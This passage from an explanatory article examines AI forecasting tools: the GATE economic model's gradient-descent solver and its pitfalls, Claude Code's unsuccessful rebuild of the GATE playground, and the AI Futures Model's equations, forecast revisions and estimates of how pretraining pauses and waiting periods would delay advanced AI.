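GATE's equations are too complex to solve exactly, so the program searches for the planner's best plan by gradient descent. It starts with a guess, calculates V, changes the plan slightly to raise V, and repeats this until the improvements become tiny or it reaches a step limit. A plan has five free numbers for each year. The program typically plans 160 years, which makes 800 numbers to adjust together, and reports only the first 80 years.

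This search can fail by stopping at a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan would be better. It may also stop too early because V has become almost flat. In either case, the playground could draw curves for a plan the planner would not choose, and a visitor could mistakenly attribute them to the inputs.

The technical paper warns of three parameters in particular:

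- A ρ far below zero makes tasks almost impossible to substitute for one another, and the calculation becomes unstable. Values very close to zero cause trouble too.
- A large η makes V nearly flat when people are rich. If consumption per person has risen a thousandfold, an extra dollar is worth about 1/22,000 of what it was at the default η, but only a billionth of a billionth at an η of 6. The program then has almost nothing to tell it whether a plan for those years is good or bad. Values very close to 1 also cause problems.
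- A very small FLOP gap makes automation jump instead of rising gradually, while a very large one can make it stall.

The paper advises staying within the recommended ranges, but the range for η starts at 1, so a value within it can still be too close to 1.

Epoch AI built in two checks. The first solves a much simpler version of the problem, with one set of decisions for each broad phase of automation. If the simple plan gives a higher V than the full one, the full search has gone wrong. The second replaces the formula for V at very high consumption with one that flattens out less, and tests whether this leads to a better plan. The page typically shows an error warning for extreme inputs. However, the solver appendix still contains a drafting note suggesting that the team explain what it does to avoid "getting stuck at a local optimum".

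For errors that these checks miss, Epoch AI advised visitors to change the inputs slightly and see whether the results change a lot. If someone sets ρ to −3 and growth collapses in 2040, they can also try −2.9 and −3.1. If growth collapses around 2040 in all three runs, the collapse probably follows from the model. If it collapses in 2031 in one of the new runs and never in the other, the solver is the likelier cause. The comparison mode suited this well. It also helps to change an input that should hardly matter, such as the size of the labour force. A 1% change there gives the solver a slightly different problem with almost the same answer.

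The check isn't conclusive. A solver can fail in the same way at all three values, and two very different plans can be so close in quality that a small change in the inputs really does change which one is best. But the check takes little effort, and unfortunately the current documentation keeps the warning about solver errors but omits the advice.

Some of GATE's strangest curves would pass the check. For example, when AI can do every task, the computation used for training falls to zero. This follows from the equations, in which training is valuable mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks that people do now. Real developers would presumably keep training AI to do work that no human can do. Epoch AI says GATE's predictions are probably poor near and after full automation.

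Outside reviewers also ran into technical problems. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found the simulations slow, and one set of inputs never produced a result. The economist Ben Golub thought the curves were too jagged and suggested smoothing them, as long as Epoch AI disclosed the smoothing. Smooth curves would be easier to read, but jagged ones can indicate that the solver is having trouble finding a solution.

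### An AI rebuilds the playground

In February 2026, Anson Ho asked Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to rebuild the entire GATE playground. This was one of three tests in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Ho gave the agent the technical paper, the original web page with its documentation, descriptions of the charts and the permitted range of every parameter.

Claude Code looked up the equations and quickly produced a working website that looked good. But many of its predictions differed vastly from the official ones, with world output growing far less than in GATE's main scenario, and it lacked the comparison mode. Ho judged the replica unusable and suspected that the solver was the hardest part, because getting it right probably requires studying many charts and correcting the code repeatedly. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try by the end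 of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027.

Ho could tell that the replica was wrong by comparing its results with the official ones. Someone who enters unusual inputs on the official page has no second version to check the results against.

The solver may not be the only cause of the discrepancy, because GATE's technical paper and current documentation give different values for some parameters. In the paper, λ and φ for software are 0.14 and 0.32, so the returns to software research, λ ÷ φ, are about 0.44. The documentation lists returns of 1.25. Ignoring the effect of the limit, a hundredfold improvement in software cuts the rate of progress to less than a quarter of its starting value with the paper's numbers, but only to about 60% with the documentation's. A replica that used the paper's values would show slower growth, as Claude Code's version did.

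There are smaller conflicts too. The paper gives the maximum software efficiency as 10^4 in one place and 10^5 in another. Its rule for updating the planner's beliefs gives different probabilities from those in the documentation's worked example. A programmer would have to ask Epoch AI which version the playground used.

Ho's test is now old by the standards of coding agents. Epoch AI has since tried newer models on a wider range of its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in October. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the next versions still didn't meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These results cover a mix of tasks, so they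 don't show whether a current model could rebuild GATE.

AI does better at checking economic calculations when it can start from the original code. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles. In 496 of them, the model sped up a calculation more than tenfold with similar or better accuracy. Checking a surprising GATE curve against a second solver produced this way would be a much stronger test than slightly changing the inputs.

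### How Epoch AI reads the results

Epoch AI says GATE's outputs don't represent its own view of the future. It recommends relying on broad patterns, such as investment rising before AI earns much and growth speeding up well before full automation.

The solver problem is another reason to rely on patterns, since a small error can shift a date by a few years without changing the overall pattern. But the patterns can also depend on the equations. Golub points out that ρ stays fixed throughout a simulation, although the way people and AI complement each other will probably change as AI improves. AI that now makes experienced workers more valuable might later replace or supervise them. Golub suspects that many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time.

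Greenblatt had the opposite objection, that the 95th-percentile preset gave results much less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median expectation for takeoff. No change to the inputs seemed to close the gap. Greenblatt suspected the cause was how the model treats research by AI that is faster or more capable than people, but wasn't sure, partly because of the trouble with the website.

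## How the AI Futures Model works and which of its inputs readers are shown first

The AI Futures Model simulates one leading AI company rather than the world economy, and it has no planner. The forecasters enter in advance how fast the company's computing and research staff will grow, and they also assume how it splits its chips between experiments, training and running AI. When the model came out in December 2025, a reader asked why the program doesn't look for the best split instead. A developer replied that the team would have liked more time to look into this but expected it to matter less than other things, and had found it confusing what "optimal" should mean here.

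GATE's program must search for a plan that covers 160 years, and it can settle on a bad one. The AI Futures Model avoids this problem because it leaves out the optimisation and calculates forward from today's values in small steps. The drawback is that the modelled company hires people and buys chips on the same schedule whether AI research is stalling or accelerating rapidly.

### From experiments to effective compute

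The model treats software research as a matter of running experiments and learning from them. *Experiment throughput*, the amount of experimental work the company gets through in a given time, depends on the coding labour that builds the experiments and the computation that runs them. In simplified form:

X = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is experiment throughput, C is the computation available for experiments, and L is the coding labour of people and AI together. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much computation matters. This is the CES formula again, with chips as the likely bottleneck. Suppose that a is 0.5, ρ is −1, and C, L and X all start at 1. Unlimited coding labour would then raise X to 2 and no further, unless the company also got more chips. (These are round numbers for illustration, not the model's defaults.)

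Throughput counts experiments without regard to whether they were worth running. That depends on *research taste*, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Multiplying the two gives research effort:

R = X × T

T is the average value that the company's researchers, human or AI, get from each experiment. Research effort then improves the software:

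dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency S rises. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R × S^(−β), so β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β at 0.8, software that is ten times as efficient needs about six times as much research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Davidson's measure of returns to research, r, is 1/β, so Davidson's best guess of 1.25 corresponds to a β of 0.8.

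The last step is the familiar product:

E = S × C_train

where C_train is the computation in the company's training run and E is effective compute. A higher E adds to L and eventually to T, which closes the loop.

Until August 2026, a better algorithm in the model improved the company's AI as soon as somebody discovered it. In reality, the company has to train a new system before it benefits. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading system's training run explicitly, which made simulated takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

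### Coding, then taste, then self-improvement

The same equations apply throughout, but different parts of them matter at different times, so the forecasters divide the simulation into three stages.

The first stage of the model ends with AC, an AI that could do as much coding as a present-day company's human programmers would do without AI, using no more than 5% of the company's computation. The original version estimates when AC will arrive from METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The forecasters use an 80% success rate, extend METR's trend, and guess which time horizon would correspond to AC.

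The AI Futures Model extrapolates the time horizon trend over effective compute, whereas METR's simple extrapolation uses calendar time. In the AI Futures Model, the time horizon therefore grows more slowly if chip supply or investment slows down, and faster if AI speeds up research.

The trend can also curve upwards for a reason unrelated to faster research. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in a sense, an infinite time horizon. If such an AI will ever exist, the trend has to reach infinity at some finite point, which it never does if all doublings take equally long. So the forecasters make each doubling easier than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction d less time than the one before, all the doublings together take D/d months. With a first doubling of four months and a reduction of 10% each time, the horizon becomes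 infinite after 40 months. Visitors who find this implausible can choose equal doublings, or doublings that get harder.

In the second stage, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researchers. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which makes all human researchers obsolete. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding helps when chips are scarce, how good AI's taste already is when AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves.

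The third stage is self-improvement after SAR. The forecasters track it with several milestones. One is the top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A later one is superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. The forecasters call the step from research ability to these general abilities very rough.

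By this time extra coding labour adds little, because there aren't enough chips for all the experiments that AI could code. The fastest takeoffs therefore come from taste. Suppose that nothing else changes and that T grows in proportion to S^m. The growth rate of software is then

g(S) = X × S^(m − β)

If m is larger than β, better taste outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates without more chips. The forecasters call this a *taste-only singularity*. If m is smaller, taste alone can't keep progress from slowing. Under the same simplification, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last.

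With Lifland's median inputs of December 2025, each doubling would have taken 20% longer than the one before. But doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations, so the two outcomes were fairly close in likelihood. In August 2026 Lifland raised the estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and the estimate of how much more the top researcher gets from an experiment than the median one from 3.7 times to 4 times, because of a forthcoming evaluation of research taste from P-Zero Research. By a rough calculation that leaves β unchanged, the new values reduce the 20% to about 6%. Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast AI's taste improves is 3, which would make each doubling about a tenth *shorter* than the last. Lifland and Kokotajlo work together on the model but disagree about whether doublings will get longer or shorter, and no direct measurement yet settles who is right.

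A simulation without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence. It may do so in a few years because the supply of chips keeps growing, or the intelligence explosion may stall until much more computation is available.

### Five sliders out of 33 parameters

This table shows how some of the main inputs enter the calculation.

| Input | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|
| Time horizon required for AC | AI needs more effective compute to replace human coders, so AC comes later |
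| Present doubling time of the time horizon | The same, because each doubling uses up more progress |
| Reduction from one doubling to the next | The time horizon shoots up sooner, and AC comes earlier |
| Importance of computation in experiments (a) | Extra coding labour adds less to throughput |
| Difficulty of finding new ideas (β) | Software improvement slows more as efficiency rises |
| Speed at which AI's taste improves | T rises faster with effective compute, which mainly shortens the second and third stages |
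| Value of the top researcher's experiments relative to the median's | Each improvement in taste adds more to T |

The main page has sliders for five of the model's 33 parameters, chosen because a basic sensitivity analysis ranked them highest. The others are under advanced settings, where checkboxes also let visitors switch off whole features of the model. After each change, a server solves the equations and sends back new curves in about a second, so visitors can try dozens of values in one sitting.

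One reader still found the number of parameters overwhelming and felt obliged to trust the people who had estimated them. The developers address this with the layout described above, which lets visitors start with the five inputs that matter most and simplify the model by unticking boxes.

Showing readers five main sliders first reduces the number of inputs they face more than it reduces how much they must trust the forecasters. Someone who moves only those five accepts the forecasters' values for the other 28. The forecasters say that only some of the values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Inputs that rank high in a sensitivity analysis can also be hard to judge. A reader can look up how fast METR's time horizon has been doubling, but hardly anyone outside an AI company has a basis for saying how fast AI's research taste improves.

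The ranking also depends on the version of the model. The time horizon required for AC matters a great deal in versions where the time horizon sets the date, but it has no effect in the version that visitors have seen first since August 2026.

### Why the time horizon lost its place

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the first revision of the forecasts, kept the original method but added newly tested systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and switched to METR's revised set of measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

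Part of that shift came from an input that no one can measure, the time horizon required for AC. Kokotajlo lowered it from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him overall. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months if each doubling takes four months.

By August the forecasters considered this a huge weakness of the method. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* expresses doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to AC. It also says that people disagree strongly about how much easier the doublings get, which can produce vastly different dates. For instance, with Kokotajlo's December 2025 inputs, AC arrives five years later if the doublings don't get easier.

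The August revision therefore added two more ways to anchor the AC date. A dropdown above the second chart lets visitors choose coding uplift, revenue or time horizon as the anchor, and coding uplift comes first.

All three set the same quantity, the effective compute at which AC arrives. The part of the model that combines human and AI coding labour has three things left to fix:

- how large coding uplift is today;
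- how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, which determines whether automation comes gradually or almost all at once;
- how capable AI must be before it can handle the full range of tasks.

With the revenue or time-horizon anchor, the required capability comes from an outside trend. With the uplift anchor, the visitor instead enters how fast uplift is growing now. Only one required capability fits that growth rate, given today's uplift and the spread of difficulty, and the model uses it to calculate the AC date.

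The full model calculates the uplift at AC, which is an input in the small three-input model. The median result is 32, compared with Kokotajlo's 20. The forecasters suspect 32 is a little high, because the full model doesn't account for AI doing some coding tasks by less efficient means than people would use. In the full model, the share of coding tasks that are automated follows an S-shaped curve, so growth in uplift looks steady while AC is far away and speeds up as AC gets near. The small model can't represent this speedup.

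For the revenue anchor, the forecasters assume that the leading AI developer's yearly revenue grows exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark score that the page now shows. So far revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. In the model, the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, with the leading system at 161 points in August 2026 and the score rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, revenue would grow tenfold each year, as Anthropic's has for several years. The forecasters expect a slowdown and use medians of five- to sevenfold for current yearly growth. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it has just reached AC.

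A company's revenue can rise for reasons other than better AI, such as devoting more of its chips to serving customers or earning a higher margin on them. The forecasters account for this only through their choice of inputs.

### Weighting the three anchors

Each forecaster runs the model with all three anchors, then combines the three sets of simulations by giving each anchor a weight. Uplift gets the most weight. The AI Futures Project says this is because it is clearer how much uplift AC would bring than what time horizon or revenue it would need, and because uplift seems to grow more steadily with effective compute than the time horizon does. The time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, and it reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does.

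The dropdown shows one anchor at a time, so its default chart is not the forecasters' combined view. Each forecaster also goes on to adjust the mixture by hand. In August these adjustments pointed in different directions:

- Kokotajlo moved AC one month earlier. Real progress had been running at about 75% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, and continuing at that pace would put AC in mid-2027.
- Lifland moved it later, as before.
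- Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, found the model overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%.

Halstead's adjustment to takeoff was the most elaborate. Halstead gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to allow for automated chip research and production. Halstead also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, to allow for unknown steps that can't be hurried. Visitors can't reproduce this adjustment by changing the model's inputs, because it changes the results after the equations have run.

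The forecasters were surprised that the three anchors gave similar AC dates, and they became somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs without working out the dates, was "struck" by the agreement and treated the three methods as independent. The methods are only partly independent, because all three use the same projections of computing and staff, which nobody had updated since December 2025, and each includes the same person's guess about what the world looks like when AC arrives. An error in these shared inputs would move all three dates together.

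### The forecasts since November 2026

Less than three months later, new evidence suggested a shared error of this kind. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Kokotajlo's simulations were the fastest of the forecasters', and fewer than 4% of them had reached that multiplier by November 2026.

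To speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, AI would have to make employees more than 1.7 times as productive, because the supply of chips for experiments would stay the same.

Lifland and colleagues didn't have time to rebuild the model, so they kept its equations and input ranges, threw out every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate, and looked at when SAR arrived in the rest. They compared the result with several simpler methods.

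| Method | Arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| The same, with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 also required | Later than February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
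| Anthropic's figures on how far its research tasks are automated | Late 2027 |
| A small model by Davidson, if software can improve itself without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The forecasters now expect SAR in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Before METR's estimate, even Kokotajlo gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

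The filtered result of February 2027 deserves less weight than the results of the simpler methods. Filtering leaves only a small share of the simulations, with input combinations that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. In most of these runs, AI's taste had already reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. The model also links fast progress before AC to fast progress after it, partly because the forecasters chose correlated inputs, so selecting runs with fast progress now also selects runs with a fast takeoff. When a model gives such a low probability to what then happens, its equations may well be wrong, and filtering the inputs can't fix them. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in both the inputs and the structure without reaching a firm conclusion.

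The simpler methods aren't independent of one another, since most of them rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its employees report. But they don't use the equations that failed to predict the speed-up.

Karthik Tadepalli, who had explained and largely endorsed METR's report, accepts much of the evidence but not the conclusion. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli argues that the model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research. People who expect slower progress usually dispute that step, for instance because AI will need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research, so they have no reason to change their minds because of it. The objection applies much more to the TED-AI forecast than to the SAR forecast.

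Tadepalli also thinks that growth in the computation available for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. In the model, a larger C raises throughput even if L and T stay the same. If Tadepalli is right, AI's contribution is smaller than 1.7, and the filter has selected the wrong simulations.

### The model and Anthropic's six-week delay

The latest use of the AI Futures Model is to estimate what deliberate slowdowns would achieve. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

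The next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) put the median resulting delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only two to three days. Lifland credits the figure to "our modeling" and adds that it is probably slightly too low. Lifland doesn't name the model behind this figure, but it is very likely the AI Futures Model. Another estimate in the same post links to a policy explorer on aifuturesmodel.com, and the training-run simulation was added in August partly to predict the effects of such policies.

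Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks is a large part of one company's lead over another, but it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive, because Anthropic's research continues. In the model's equations, experiments keep raising S while the increase in C_train is delayed, and the postponed run presumably starts with better algorithms than it would have had in November.

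Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. A waiting period would have a larger effect because it slows the feedback loop again with each new model. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The 14-day version would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff. These estimates are all medians of very wide distributions.

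Outsiders have used the model for the same purpose. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's most recent takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the best system already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. These figures are close to Lifland's, although they are for a later milestone. Both sets of figures come from the same equations, so their agreement suggests that outsiders can use the model competently, but it isn't evidence that a real waiting period would have this effect.

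## What changing one input shows, and what it hides

Gould and Bostock estimated the effect of a waiting period by changing one thing in a model, leaving the rest alone and comparing the dates. Most visitors to a playground do the same with a slider. The comparison is valid for those settings, but the size of the difference depends on the values of the other inputs, and the chart doesn't show this dependence. The AI Futures Project's three-input model illustrates the problem well because anyone can work through it with a calculator.

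### Three inputs, one at a time

With D for the doubling time of uplift minus one, U for the uplift now and A for the uplift at AC, the formula is

months until AC = D × log₂[(A − 1) ÷ (U − 1)]

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. The first row of this table has Kokotajlo's medians from August 2026, and the other rows have altered values.

| What changes | D | A | U | Doublings needed | Months until AC |
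|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 20 | 2 | 4.2 | 21 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 2 | 4.2 | 42 |
| U | 5 | 20 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 |
| A | 5 | 32 | 2 | 5.0 | 25 |
| D and U | 10 | 20 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 66 |

Doubling D doubles the wait, whatever the other two inputs are, because D multiplies everything else. A is inside the logarithm, so changing it affects the wait much less. Raising A from 20 to 32 adds only 0.7 of a doubling, or three and a half months. To double the wait by changing A alone, a reader would have to raise it from 20 to 362.

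Nobody can measure A today, but changing it from 20 to 32 moves the date by less than changing D from 3.5 to 5 months, which moves it by about six months. A may matter even less in reality if, as the AI Futures Project expects, the last doublings before AC take less than D months each.

Changes in U have a less even effect, and estimates of U vary widely. A METR study found that AI sped programmers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The average answer in Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey was 4. With D and A at Kokotajlo's medians, AC is 13 months away if U is 4, 33 months if it is 1.2, and 44 months if it is 1.04.

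Lowering U from 2 to 1.2 adds about 12 months. Lowering it from 1.2 to 1.04 also adds about 12 months, though the step is only a fifth as long, because both steps divide U − 1 by five. Someone who tries values between 3 and 4 on an evenly spaced slider will see the date move by three months and may decide that U is unimportant, even though a much smaller movement near the bottom of the slider shifts the date by a year.

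### Two inputs at once

Suppose a sceptic thinks that AI helps programmers less than Kokotajlo believes and that the help is growing more slowly. Setting D to 10 adds 21 months to the forecast. With D back at its original value, setting U to 1.2 adds 12 months. Adding both delays to the original forecast of 21 months gives 54 months, or early 2031. But with both sliders moved, the model gives 66 months, or early 2032.

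The missing year comes from the 2.3 extra doublings that lowering U adds. Each takes five months when D is 5 but ten months when D is 10. A reader who moves one slider at a time sees the extra doublings only at five months each.

This also makes it harder for two people who disagree to find the input responsible by swapping inputs one by one, which is one of the main hopes for playgrounds. Kokotajlo's medians and the sceptic's inputs give dates about 44 months apart, and there are two correct ways to divide that gap, depending on which input they swap first. If they swap D first, D accounts for 21 months and U for 23, so their two disagreements seem about equal in size. If they swap U first, U accounts for 12 months and D for 33, so it seems they should focus on D.

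In this model, the two people can avoid this problem by comparing ratios, because the wait is a length multiplied by a number of doublings. The sceptic's D doubles the wait and the sceptic's U multiplies it by 1.55, in either order. The effects of A and U don't interact when measured in months, so changing A to 32 and U to 1.2 together gives 36 months, the same result as adding their separate delays.

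Here the formula shows which pairs of inputs interact. The full AI Futures Model has no single formula for the AC date. A computer solves its equations step by step, and its 33 inputs make 528 pairs. A practical approach is to pick the two or three inputs one disagrees with, change them all at once, and then try them separately.

### One slider and 21 years

Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note on a simpler timelines model, found that changing one slider in the December 2025 AI Futures Model could move AC from 2028 to 2049. That version still took its AC date from METR's time horizon trend, and the slider sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets. A value of 0.9 means each doubling needs 10% less progress than the last, and a value of 1 means all doublings are equally hard. Kwa didn't think any forecast should depend so heavily on this input, and suspected that the time horizon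 is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the input's value.

Three people set the slider to 1 and got quite different dates. Kwa got 2049, and one reader got 2042. Kokotajlo, using his own values for everything else, got 2034, five years later than with doublings that get easier.

Much of the difference probably comes from another input, the time horizon that AI needs for AC. Kokotajlo's median was three years at the time, while Lifland's was about 125 years. In a simplified calculation that starts from a half-hour time horizon and counts 2,000 hours in a working year, AI needs about 13.5 doublings to reach three years and about 19 to reach 125 years.

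| | AC needs 3 years | AC needs 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 42 months | 48 months |
| All doublings take equally long | 75 months | 104 months |

If each doubling is shorter than the one before, the last five or so go by quickly, and it hardly matters whether AC needs three years or 125. If the doublings are all the same length, the stricter requirement delays AC by two and a half years. Switching to equal-length doublings delays AC by 33 months under Kokotajlo's requirement and by nearly five years under Lifland's, so the same slider has a much larger effect for someone who starts from Lifland's inputs.

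The full model makes these delays longer because its time horizon depends on effective compute, and the forecasters expect computing power to grow more slowly in later years. In METR's approximation of their projections, computation doubles each year around 2030 but grows by 25% a year by 2058. A tenfold increase takes a little over three years at the first rate and about ten at the second. So any change that delays AC into the late 2030s also slows the remaining doublings of the time horizon, which delays AC further.

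These two effects explain why Kokotajlo's date is so much earlier than the others. The seven-year gap between 2042 and 2049 is harder to explain, since neither figure came with a list of the other settings. The two readers may have started from different presets or used different versions of the site.

Kokotajlo also tried a doubling time of four months instead of five and a half. Equal doublings then gave AC in 2030, so most of the five-year delay disappeared. For the April 2026 revision, he chose a four-month doubling time and a required time horizon of one year. With those inputs, assuming equal doublings adds 19 months in the simplified calculation instead of 33. There was no new evidence about whether doublings get easier, but the question matters less because the trend reaches the required horizon sooner.

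### A slider with a side effect

Another reader of the December 2025 model noticed that moving the same slider from 0.9 to 1 also lengthened the period from AC to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. This was odd because the time horizon matters only for the first stage of the model, up to AC.

One of the developers guessed that the slider affected takeoff only by delaying its start, since a later takeoff happens when computation is growing more slowly. That guess is testable. If it is right, any other input that delays AC to the same date should produce a takeoff of the same length. The developer tried three ways of getting AC in about 2040:

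| Change to the starting inputs | AC | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling only 1% easier than the last | January 2040 | March 2044 |
| Present doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 |
| Highest possible time horizon requirement, doublings 5% easier, present doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 |

Takeoff lasts four years and two or three months in every case, which fits the guess. But the developer then pointed out that all of these inputs raise the effective compute needed for AC, which also makes the automation of coding more gradual and could slow takeoff too. The developer thought slower growth in computation was probably the larger cause, but the test couldn't separate the two.

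Visitors can use this method on any playground. When a slider changes an output that seems unrelated to it, they can return it to its original setting and use a different slider to produce the same intermediate date. If the surprising effect comes back, it depends on the date rather than on which slider produced it. Someone who had tried only the first slider might have wrongly concluded that, in this model, the difficulty of time horizon doublings directly affects how AI improves itself after AC.

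### Inputs that should move together

So far, one or two inputs have changed while the others stayed fixed. Sometimes another input should change too, because the reader's reason for changing the first also applies to it.

The clearest case is on takeoffspeeds.com, where a visitor who finds Davidson's training requirement much too high might lower it from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP and leave the FLOP gap at 10^4. An AI system that can readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive work then needs 10^27 FLOP. That is roughly the effective compute of the best systems of 2024, so the visitor has unintentionally assumed that AI could already do this much in 2024. To avoid this, the visitor has to shrink the gap too. A gap of 100 puts the 20% system at 10^29 FLOP and, for any given growth rate, halves the time needed to go from 20% to 100%. A visitor who changes only the training requirement won't see this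 faster takeoff.

The site's Monte Carlo run correlates its inputs and filters out combinations of this kind. In Epoch AI's playground for the same model, visitors enter the values themselves and must keep the two consistent. GATE handles this better because its FLOP gap fraction ties the gap to the training requirement. Lowering the default requirement from 10^36.5 to 10^33 FLOP automatically narrows the gap from six orders of magnitude to about four.

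Even the three-input model has a link of this kind, between U and D. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates D partly from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The surveys aren't quite comparable, because the first figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. Taken at face value, they imply that uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because the model in the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend.

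Now suppose a reader accepts the first survey but thinks the staff exaggerated in the second. A lower U then also means slower growth since the first survey, and so a longer D. Leaving out the forecasters' correction, the effect looks like this:

| Uplift now (U) | Months until AC if D stays at 5 | D implied by growth from 1.25 in seven months | Months until AC with that D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
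| 2 | 21 | 3.5 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 26 | 7 | 37 |

Moving U alone from 4 to 1.5 delays AC by 13 months. Moving both inputs, as this reader's reasoning requires, delays it by more than two and a half years. But doubting the surveys doesn't always mean changing both inputs. If the staff exaggerated AI's contribution threefold in both surveys, U falls from 4 to 2 and D doesn't change, because the growth between the surveys is still twelvefold. The forecasters make much the same point when they argue that bias would affect the doubling time only if it had grown a lot. So the reader has to decide both whether the surveys are biased and whether the bias has been growing.

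The slider behind the 2049 date is linked to another input, the time horizon required for AC, in a way that is harder to quantify. Kokotajlo has argued that anyone who insists on equal doublings, but expects AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length, must mean something else by "time horizon", because equal doublings never take it to infinity. The time horizon required for AC would then need rethinking too, so he wasn't sure that he should have kept his other inputs fixed when he got 2034.

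Kwa made a more concrete objection to the combination behind 2049. The model's website listed the uplift at the start of 2026 as 1.6, which in a simple model means that AI had automated 37.5% of coding work. If the share a year earlier was at most 20%, an S-shaped curve through those two points reaches 95% at a time horizon of about 14 years, far below Lifland's 125. Someone who sets doublings to be equally hard and leaves the requirement at 125 years is therefore assuming that automation will advance much more slowly than it has recently. One of the model's developers replied that there was too little evidence about current uplift to conclude much. The 1.6 was also out of date, because the developers had changed it to 1.8 and forgotten to update the page. The higher figure would strengthen Kwa's argument. The developer was right about the evidence at the time, but the objection still shows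 that values can be hard to believe together even when each looks defensible alone.

The AI Futures Project correlates some inputs in its own simulations, such as those for progress in coding and in research taste. With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, 17% of all simulations had very strong self-improvement, in which better research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less than about 70% as long as the last. Partly because of the correlation, the share was 35% among simulations in which AI matched a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than AC, by the end of 2027. A visitor who drags a time horizon slider until coding is automated in 2027 leaves research taste unchanged, and so sees a slower takeoff than is typical of the forecasters' simulations with such an early date.

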